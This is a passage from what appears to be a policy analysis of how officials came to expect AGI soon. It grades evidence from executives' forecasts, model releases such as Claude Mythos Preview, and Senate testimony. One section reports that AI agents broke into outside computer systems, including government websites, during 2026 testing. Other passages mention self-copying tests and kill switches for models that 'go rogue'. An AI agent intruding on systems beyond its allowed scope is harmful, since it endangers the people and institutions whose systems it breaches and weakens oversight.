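The source of Ben Buchanan's timeline is less clear. In his March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, President Biden's former AI adviser said he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI and said he didn't know whether AGI as usually defined would arrive in the next four years, though he expected something like it. Buchanan was much more hesitant than the headline, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", suggests, so his answers are weaker support than the headline for citing the interview as official confirmation that AGI will arrive by 2029.

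It is also unclear what the government knew that others did not. Buchanan observed that the Defense Department had not funded this technology as it had funded earlier revolutionary ones, so officials lacked the inside knowledge they were used to. An adviser in his position could learn from public results, from the tests that the US AI Safety Institute had begun to run, and from the companies themselves, but the interview doesn't show how much he relied on each. His forecast was grade 2 evidence plus his own inference if he relied mainly on public trends, but grade 4 evidence if he relied mainly on what executives told him, even though he worked at the White House.

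Klein began by saying that people from AI companies and from government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive. The two groups may have reached that conclusion separately, but if the officials had formed their views in meetings with the companies, their statements were not independent evidence for it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims made for large language models, replied that AGI within two or three years was unlikely. He argued that the models still made things up and reasoned unreliably, and that developers could not count on fixing this by making them larger. His objection is to the forecast, so it would apply even if Buchanan had excellent sources. It was based on the models of early 2025, so how well it has held up depends on what later models can do. Buchanan's White House papers might reveal more about his sources, but US law generally closes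 such records to public requests for five years after a president leaves office, here until 2030.

### Other statements with a source to trace

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, also from 2025, says the next generation of frontier models is expected to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Negele and colleagues also quote the phrase "matching human capabilities". The sentence doesn't identify who expects this. Nor does it necessarily mean that AGI is near, since a model can be a step toward AGI and still be far from it.

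Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital affairs, made a stronger claim than von der Leyen. According to Shrishak and Birhane, he said in a speech that machines now surpass people in intelligence, which he called "what previously made us unique". They say he offered no evidence and endorsed Huang in the same speech. The endorsement shows that Wildberger trusted Huang, though he may have got the idea from someone else. His claim was about the present, so it doesn't show when he expected AGI.

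In Britain, Lord Tarassenko's source was the International AI Safety Report, which is much easier to check than the Commission's source because it is public and has its own references. In the United States, Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by outside forecasters in which AGI arrives around 2027, but this does not show that he agreed with it.

Official American documents contain less evidence of who, if anyone, had persuaded the officials who wrote them that AGI was near. The December 2025 defense law left the question of timing to a Pentagon committee, and Trump's "super intelligence" order mainly changed a name.

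| Official or document | Claim | Source on record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | Amodei, Altman and Huang | 4 |
| Same speech | Same claim | Bengio, Commission departments, scientific literature | Too little detail to grade |
| AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | The next models will be a leap toward AGI | None in the sentence itself | None |
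| Wildberger, 2025 | Machines already surpass human intelligence | Endorsed Huang in the same speech | 4, if Huang was the source |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Something like AGI, quite likely by January 2029 | No specific source identified | Between 2 and 4 |
| Lord Tarassenko, early 2026 | Capabilities are improving faster than anticipated | International AI Safety Report | Varies by finding |

### Why traceable cases may be unrepresentative

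The six entries in the table can't establish that officials who expected AGI soon mostly got the idea from chief executives, partly because of how the entries came to light. The ICCL asked about von der Leyen's forecast because it sounded wrong to people who already distrusted the industry. Shrishak and Birhane chose Wildberger as a further example of the same failing. Critics have little reason to spend three months finding out why a minister said something cautious, so their requests will tend to turn up the worst-sourced claims.

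The sources officials name are probably skewed toward published reports. A legislator who became worried about AGI over dinner with an executive will still prefer to cite a report by 100 scientists. Officials who rely on classified analysis can't cite it, and those who changed their minds after using a chatbot at home may not think of that as a source.

The best-documented case comes from Brussels, even though the companies whose executives the Commission quoted are all American and probably had far more contact with officials in Washington. The main reason may be that the ICCL could put its question to the Commission under EU rules on access to documents, while Buchanan's White House papers remain closed.

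## Model releases and incidents, from ChatGPT to December 2026

Products and incidents are convincing evidence of what AI can do now because officials don't have to trust a forecaster, as they do with predictions of AGI. An official who types a question into ChatGPT can judge the answer herself, and one whose agency has suffered a break-in by an AI system doesn't need to be persuaded that AI can hack. But neither kind of evidence includes a date for AGI, so officials have to estimate one themselves.

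Suppose that in 2016 an official expected a machine to write a passable speech by 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050. ChatGPT writes such a speech in early 2023, seven years ahead of her schedule. If she thinks only writing turned out easier than expected, she has no reason to change her date for AGI. If she thinks everything is running seven years early, she moves AGI to 2043. If she thinks progress takes half the time she had allowed (7 years instead of 14), she also halves the 20 years between the speech and AGI, and gets 2033. To choose between these dates, she needs evidence about the rate of progress, which one product can't supply. An official who had no expectations in 2016 may be just as impressed, but she has no earlier estimate to correct.

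### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In January 2023, Representative Jake Auchincloss gave a House floor speech that ChatGPT had written, and Representative Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, introduced a resolution that it had written. Lieu also argued in the New York Times for a federal agency to regulate AI.

GPT-4, a more capable model, followed on March 14. About two weeks later Senator Chris Murphy wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, and added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that his description was dangerously misinformed. The model had learned chemistry from text that people wrote, in a training process that OpenAI designed. Murphy was roughly right that the model could answer chemistry questions, which anyone could check, but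 wrong about how it had learned to. His error matters more for forecasting AGI than what he got right, because a system that decides for itself what to learn would be much closer to AGI than one that engineers train on text.

Reuters reported in May 2023 that President Biden had also experimented with ChatGPT. That October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, some bad AI poetry, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the president was impressed and alarmed. Most of these examples concern deception, a present danger, and Reed's account doesn't show that they gave Biden a view on AGI. Senator Richard Blumenthal had given his colleagues a similar demonstration in May, when he opened a hearing with a recording of his cloned voice reading a statement written by ChatGPT.

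Governments acted quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month over privacy concerns. The British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including testing their models before release. Biden's executive order followed at the end of October, about seven and a half months after GPT-4's release. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models share some safety test results with the government (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

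The British and American institutes that test models did not exist until November 2023, so officials had to rely on their own use of the products, on what OpenAI published and on their advisers. That was enough for most of these measures. A regulator can find out that a chatbot collects personal data without testing the model in a laboratory. The products were not the only influence on officials, since prominent warnings about AI reached Washington and London in the same months. That overlap also makes it hard to isolate the products' effect in the 2022 and 2023 survey of local officials.

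### o3, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5

The next three releases pushed officials in different directions. On December 20, 2024, a month before Biden left office, OpenAI announced the results of o3, a model that works through problems at length before answering. The model scored far better than earlier ones on hard mathematics and on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, but the public could not use the full version until April, so officials at first had only the scores to judge it by. Yoshua Bengio added a note about o3 to the first International AI Safety Report, which reached about thirty governments in January, but there is little public evidence that the results changed officials' views. Ben Buchanan gave his forecast of extraordinarily capable systems about ten weeks after the announcement, but he had worked on AI for years and may well have held the same view before it.

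DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump called it a wake-up call. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said American intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Warner's remark is better evidence of changed beliefs than most, because it implies that the agencies had expected something else. But the surprise was mainly about how close a Chinese company had come to the American ones, and an official could conclude that China had nearly caught up without concluding that either country was near AGI.

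In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for experiments with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can control other software. R1 probably made such spending easier to justify, but the Biden administration had already told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to experiment more aggressively because of the same worry about China. Hindustan Times reported that by that summer every American intelligence agency was using chatbots on secret material. Katrina Mulligan, a former defense official who ran OpenAI's work with these agencies, still thought adoption was too slow, while skeptics thought the hopes for the technology were inflated, so daily use evidently hadn't settled how good it was, let alone how good it would become.

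OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Two days later David Sacks, then Trump's "AI and crypto czar", wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were converging in performance, whereas the doomers had predicted that one would improve itself and pull far ahead of the others. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been effectively proven wrong. Unlike Trump and Warner on R1, both advisers were discussing when AGI would arrive, and they thought it further off. Sacks had distrusted the predictions before GPT-5, though, so the release may only have given him an occasion to say so.

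| Release | What officials could check themselves | What they had to take from the developer | Direction of public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Anything they typed into a free website | How OpenAI had trained it | Toward regulation |
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | The model, for paying users | Exam scores, size and training data | Toward regulation and testing before release |
| o3, Dec 2024 | Nothing at first, though the nonprofit ARC Prize ran its own puzzle test | Most other scores | Little visible |
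| DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 | The model itself, which anyone could download | The low cost of training | Toward competing with China |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | The model, through ChatGPT | Most scores on release day | Toward a later date for AGI, among Trump's advisers |

### Claude Mythos Preview reaches the White House

In early 2026 the Trump administration still tended to see fear of AI as a bigger problem than AI itself. Vance had said in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and Sacks had complained of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that would have left American companies largely free to develop AI as they liked, according to GZERO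 Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

Eighteen days later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike, so that they could strengthen their defenses first. Most officials therefore couldn't try it. Even CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still had no access about two weeks after the announcement.

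Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to GZERO Media, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss what the model could do to the banking system. At that point they would have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account and on what its first users had found. Meeting on that evidence was defensible, because it took little of the bankers' time and would give them some extra weeks to fix their software if Anthropic had not exaggerated.

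Vance's alarm is the best-documented change of view in the episode. Sarkari Forms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a call Vance held in April with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined him. Vance told the executives that models such as Mythos could be used against small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, that the towns' governments were not equipped to cope, and that "we all need to work together on this."

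People familiar with the matter told the Journal that a White House briefing before the call had helped cause Vance's concern. Their account is better evidence than timing alone because they linked the briefing to the change, though Vance might explain it differently. The Journal did not report who gave the briefing or what they showed him. The evidence he was shown was grade 4 if Anthropic's staff supplied it, but grade 1 if a government agency had found flaws by running the model.

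By early May the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer. This was the most relevant kind of government test, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also ran its own tests. But it is unclear whether the NSA had any results when Bessent and Powell met the bankers, or when Vance made his call.

### The meeting with Amodei

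On April 17 Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was then fighting the government in court. Anthropic had refused to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its models because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t". Afterward the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", and Anthropic described it similarly.

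Some officials distrusted Anthropic's motives. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," one told Axios, adding that the tactic was working. The suspicion is reasonable, since the government was trying to shut Anthropic out and the company would obviously benefit if the government needed its newest model. But that doesn't mean the model was less capable than Anthropic claimed. Another official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models.

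The meeting is also less clear as evidence of fear, because the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos. They would have wanted a good tool for finding flaws in their own software whether or not they feared what others might do with it, and a friendlier tone toward Amodei was an easy way to get access.

### The turn toward reviewing models before release

By late April officials were discussing rules as well as access. Cairncross's office held two meetings with companies and trade groups, and on May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create a working group of executives and officials. The options included a formal review of new models before release. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, some officials wanted a weaker arrangement in which the government would see new models first but could not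 block their release. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. It cited security and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users as well. Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power.

The next day the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration had renamed from the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. So the government had people who could check developers' claims, but it is less certain that it had enough of them. Goldman reported that Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the center, and that a conservative think tank considered it underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts.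 CAISI's tests also depended on the cooperation of the companies that built the models.

On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only after they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it works safely, so this would have been stricter than Biden's regime, which mainly required reports.

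Mythos probably sped up this turn but did not start all of it. Cairncross's office was also drafting a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites one of two sources as saying that this work began before Mythos. The March 20 framework had already called for agencies to have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. Officials also faced electoral pressure, because polls showed that only a minority of voters viewed AI positively and that a growing number feared for their jobs.

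### Sacks's dissent and the disputes inside the administration

Sacks, who had by then left his White House post for an advisory council on science and technology, accepted that the new models could hack but objected to the alarm. "People are treating this like some existential threat," he said on his podcast. He didn't think it was one as long as companies used the same tools to strengthen their defenses. He told Fox Business that the real issue was Chinese models, which would have advanced hacking abilities "within the next six months or so". He argued that the government should harden its systems and worry less about what American laboratories did. If he was right about China, a review that delayed American models would give defenders only a few extra months.

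Hassett dropped his comparison with the FDA after about a week. Wiles wrote on X that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes most intervention in business, said that the FDA approach would upend Trump's policy. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

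Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, or the national security agencies should do the testing. Days after CAISI announced its agreements, somebody told its staff, without explanation, to take the web page down. Cairncross's control over the response frustrated officials who wanted more say in it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that by June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought he lacked urgency.

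That month Trump signed the order that set up a voluntary framework for developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had meanwhile imposed export controls on Anthropic, in a dispute that led to the takedown of its Mythos and Fable models. The administration had opposed regulation at the start of the spring, but it was now deciding which models Anthropic could offer. The same Axios report described the result as effectively a licensing regime.

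Part of this change came from turnover. Sacks had stepped back, Krishnan was preparing to leave, and influence had passed to Bessent, Wiles and Lutnick, none of whom had built the earlier policy. The policy could therefore have reversed even if Sacks and Krishnan had not changed their minds.

### Cyber danger or the date of AGI

Vance spoke of banks, hospitals and water plants, and Hassett of software vulnerabilities. Neither gives a date for AGI in reports of the episode. Goldman noted that the administration presented its new interest in testing as a response to immediate threats to national security, and said much less about existential danger than the Biden administration had. Platformer's phrase "doomer moment" is a little misleading, because the officials mainly feared that hackers would get hold of AI, while doomers mainly fear that people will lose control of it.

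The policies fit this reading, since repairing software, testing models for hacking ability and limiting who can use them all defend against a hacking tool. Vance may have drawn a larger conclusion in private. The year before, he had read a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, but none of his reported remarks on the call show that Mythos made him believe it.

Officials and former officials made forecasts about particular abilities. Sacks's six-month forecast was about when Chinese models would become good at hacking. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media that Anthropic would have a model twice as powerful as Mythos in four months and one eight times as powerful in a year. He was extrapolating a trend of doubling every four months, but he didn't say what "powerful" measured or where AGI lay on the scale. Someone who accepted his numbers would have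 good reason to expect rapid progress, but couldn't estimate when AGI would arrive without knowing how many more doublings it required.

Hassett called Mythos "the first" and wanted a process for later models, so he evidently expected others like it. That is a belief about the direction of progress, and perhaps its speed, and is probably the most we can infer from the episode about officials' timelines.

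### The agent incidents and the September accord

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems, including government websites, during testing. These incidents are harder to dismiss than benchmark scores because the victims are outside the company and can confirm the break-in. But outsiders usually need the developer's records to learn that the intruder was an AI agent and what it was trying to do, so most accounts of these incidents are grade 3 at best. This reliance on the developer's records also gives the developer some control over when officials find out. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI's executives had known about one break-in for weeks before it became public.

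Congress did little at first. The Senate was on recess until September 14, and Irwin described politicians as busy with everything except passing AI bills. But Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

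Early in September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". Later that month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning of existential risk, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Trump then signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the heads of six technology companies on September 29. The accord therefore followed pleas from the companies as well as the incidents.

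The accord is weak evidence that Trump had changed his mind. It was voluntary, it asked companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and he kept encouraging "self-policing", in the words of WPXI's Associated Press report. A president who thought the warnings were a hoax could have signed it without giving up much, especially when a poll that month found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. There is no record of any government body checking the companies' accounts of the incidents before the signing, and the external auditors were to start work afterward.

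### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress's bills

The White House unveiled its Super Intelligence Force in October. That week Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). His phrase refers to losing control of a model, which is closer to the belief that AI could be catastrophic than anything Vance said in April. In early December the force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

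Federal rules were still formally voluntary. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November, lists several bipartisan proposals in Congress for audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, none of which had become law. In practice, the administration had gone further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model.

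The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would let CAISI make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Its sponsors must think that capabilities could grow dangerously fast, and that AI systems might soon do much of the research themselves. Most of the provisions would take effect only after 18 months, perhaps because the sponsors did not expect AGI as early as 2027, or perhaps because they followed the normal practice of giving a new regulator time to get started. But the Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost at once, which suggests that the sponsors wanted some protection in case the danger came early.

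### The encryption disclosures

On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Hashim and colleagues identify the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic.

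In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office were calmer, writing that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. They also described advances in "Super Intelligence" (the government's name for AI since Trump's September order) as the fastest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution.

Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that, according to a US official, the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published two days earlier. Anthropic had described a possible line of attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It had shown the results beforehand to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, and it said that they had no practical consequences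 for today's systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The NSA's guidance supports the official's account, because it left the lattice-based standards unchanged, and it would have been odd to push everyone toward those standards in response to a discovery that weakened them.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had been worried for some time. Weeks before the warning, the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither the agency nor the companies confirmed this. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the coverage, adds that the NSA had itself spent months using AI to check encryption standards and kept the results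 secret.

It is quite plausible that those checks covered the weaknesses the companies disclosed, in which case the warning rested on grade 1 evidence. Hacking ability is hard to judge without running the model, but an attack on a cipher is mathematics, which NSA staff can work through on paper. The agencies, however, wrote only that they had reached their assessment "in consultation with" the companies. They may have verified the discoveries and asked the companies about details, or they may have relied on the companies to judge how serious the discoveries were. The companies had some interest in the reassuring half of the answer, because no firm would want to be responsible for breaking the internet's encryption.

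Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the official declined to name the companies and publishing the attacks would have helped anyone who wanted to use them. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual". Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in supporting the upgrade. They would have had good reason to support it even without the new discoveries, because spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later.

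In June, before any of this became public, Trump had ordered agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for one use and 2031 for another, and to finish the rest by 2035. The threat from quantum computers was enough to justify those dates. Between June and December the NSA changed its advice for the most sensitive networks to "immediately", and gave the AI companies' discoveries as part of the reason. The NSA seems to have shortened a timeline because of what developers told it, but that timeline was for the failure of encryption, and could shorten without AGI being any closer.

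## Briefings and testimony by heads of AI companies

Chief executives gave officials dates, which officials could not get from products or incidents. Between 2023 and 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met presidents and prime ministers, and Altman and Amodei also testified to the Senate. In 2023 they talked mostly about risk, but by June 2026 they were telling heads of government that they had between one and five years.

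A forecast by the head of an AI company is grade 4 evidence in any setting, but the setting determines how well anyone can check afterward what the person said.

### What can be checked afterward

Witnesses at the 2023 Senate hearings spoke under oath, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) page for the July hearing links to the published record and written statements. The oath makes lying a crime, which is useful for assessing factual claims, such as Altman's statement that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. It is much less useful for assessing forecasts, since a witness who expects AGI in three years can be wrong without lying. The transcript is more useful for forecasts because it preserves the witness's exact words, including hesitations, and the question that prompted them.

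A written submission also preserves exact words, and a company's staff have time to choose them. But it doesn't allow follow-up questions, which produced some of the most informative answers in 2023.

The public record of a closed meeting contains only what participants choose to release, which may be a summary by the host, excerpts from the speaker, or anonymous remarks. Someone may have mentioned a date for AGI even if the summary doesn't include one.

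### The White House and Downing Street, May 2023

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) summary says that the officials met the executives to share concerns about AI, and that President Biden dropped by to stress the companies' responsibility to make products safe before release. It lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) lists much the same risks. Neither text mentions AGI. Going by the summary, the officials were trying to influence the executives at least as much as the executives were trying to influence them.

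Twenty days later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. According to *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the three executives published by the UK government, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (quoted in The National, 2023). The statement went further than the White House had on whether AI could be catastrophic, but it gave no date for when that might happen. Because both sides issued it, it doesn't show who wanted the word "existential". All three executives signed the public statement on extinction risk six days later, so they had no objection to such language.

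### Altman's testimony

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, between the two meetings. The quotations here come from a rush transcript (Hendrix 2023, in *Transcript*) that mislabels a few speakers. Altman gave no date for AGI. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how licensing would work, he said licensing was meant for the period "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", and added that "this may take a long time, I'm not sure". Near the end he urged the senators to discuss more capable systems as well as current ones. He said he didn't know how far away the more capable systems were, "but maybe not, not super far". That remark was about systems more capable than GPT-4, which could arrive long before AGI, so it doesn't imply a shorter AGI timeline than his answer to Hirono.

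Sam Altman's written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which OpenAI published, made AI sound quite modest. He called current models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to the autocomplete on a phone (quoted in beSpacific, *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*).

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later disputed Ben Buchanan's forecast, was the only person at the hearing who gave a number of years for AGI. "Maybe let's say it's 50 years," he said, while arguing that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of jobs. He was more uncertain about AI that improves itself, which he thought could take two years or twenty. On its own, the hearing gave senators little reason to expect AGI soon.

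Altman proposed that the senators set up an agency to license the most capable models, along with independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as models copying themselves onto other computers. Senators Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch both spoke in favor of an agency, which didn't require a view on AGI. Graham compared it to the licensing of nuclear power plants. Welch said Congress could not keep up with technology, which he thought had also been true of social media.

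### Amodei's two to three years

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on July 25 and was much more specific. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorted risks into three groups. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or imminent. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, especially in biology. Long-term risks would come from increasingly autonomous systems and might include a threat to humanity as a whole. Amodei gave no date for the long-term risks and called them "abstract and distant".

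He based the two to three years on a calculation. He wrote that the power or intelligence of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing by two to five times a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of nearly 6 times a year at the low end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times at the high end (5 × 2 × 2), or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years.

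The range is very wide, but even its low end is enormous, so the argument that much more powerful training was coming didn't depend on precise figures. The argument about what that training would produce is weaker. All three quantities describe what goes into a model, and they can't show what a model trained with 180 times as much could do in a laboratory. Amodei relied for that on Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. The study found that current models could fill in some of the hard steps in producing a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He then wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. An extrapolation needs at least two points, and the testimony describes results for only one generation of models. He had a good reason to leave out the details, which might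 have helped an attacker, and he offered senators a private briefing. But nobody can check from the public record how he got from the study to the date.

The forecast is also hard to judge now that the three years have passed. Amodei made it conditional on a lack of safeguards, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute it. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make such weapons. That decision fits his forecast, but it again rested on Anthropic's own judgment.

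Under questioning, Amodei went further than he had in writing. He said truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole, whole lot more than that", according to the second *Transcript* by Hendrix (2023). When Senator Josh Hawley asked about American dependence on chips from Taiwan, Amodei said new chip plants would take five to seven years, whereas the dangerous applications were two to three years away and autonomous AI perhaps not much further. That argument for building plants faster depends heavily on the dates. A truly autonomous system would not necessarily be AGI, because it could act without supervision and still be worse than people at most tasks.

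### How the date moved

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, reported the forecast fairly accurately in his opening remarks. He said several witnesses had put the worst biological dangers about two years away. He later said of "superhuman AI" that "we're perhaps just a couple of years away." He thought all the witnesses agreed it was not decades away.

Blumenthal had merged two forecasts. Amodei had given two to three years for biological misuse, and Yoshua Bengio, who testified with him and Stuart Russell, had said that human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away. Amodei partly corrected Blumenthal by replying that the risks from autonomous models would come later than the biological ones, but he didn't point out the mistake. Bengio repeated that human-level AI could take a couple of decades. Blumenthal's timeline was shorter than any the three witnesses had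 given aloud.

Amodei also told the senators, in writing and under oath, that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials on the biology study and that all of them found the results "disquieting". He is unlikely to have invented this, but he didn't name the officials, and his own company gave the briefings. His testimony is evidence that the briefings raised concern specifically about weapons.

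### The AI Insight Forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine AI Insight Forums on September 13, 2023, a day after Blumenthal's subcommittee held another public hearing (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). The forum was closed to reporters, and its guests included Altman, Pichai, Nadella, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley refused to attend, partly because he objected to letting the largest technology companies advise senators behind closed doors.

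Schumer said afterward that he had asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI and that all of them had raised a hand. Their answers were about policy and are not evidence of what the senators believed before or after. Many participants in the series published written statements, but there is no transcript of the discussions.

The best evidence of how the nine forums affected beliefs about AGI is the policy roadmap that their organizers, Schumer and three other senators, published in May 2024. The senators wrote that there was no wide agreement on what AGI meant, and they asked Senate committees to define it better and assess how likely it was. They therefore took AGI seriously enough to want an estimate of its likelihood, but had not adopted one from anyone else.

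### A closed briefing and a written date in 2025

In January 2025 Axios reported that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US government officials on January 30. The report described expectations of "Ph.D.-level" AI agents and set off speculation that OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman wrote on X that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had shown officials in Washington a tool for online research during the week of January 30, which may have been the same event. No public record shows what, if anything, Altman told officials about timelines, so the briefing is not evidence that he persuaded anyone.

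In March 2025, Anthropic responded to a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on a national AI plan. It wrote that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic defined this as AI with intellectual ability "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" that could also use any computer interface a person can, work by itself on a task for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

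This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, since few people could match a Nobel Prize winner in even one discipline. It is also clear enough for someone to judge later whether such a system exists. Anthropic was less definite about the date. In the submission it wrote that powerful AI *could* emerge that soon, but on its website it wrote that it expected such systems *would* emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The first statement is about the earliest plausible date, and someone who made it might well think 2032 more likely. An official who read only the website would have seen a much firmer forecast.

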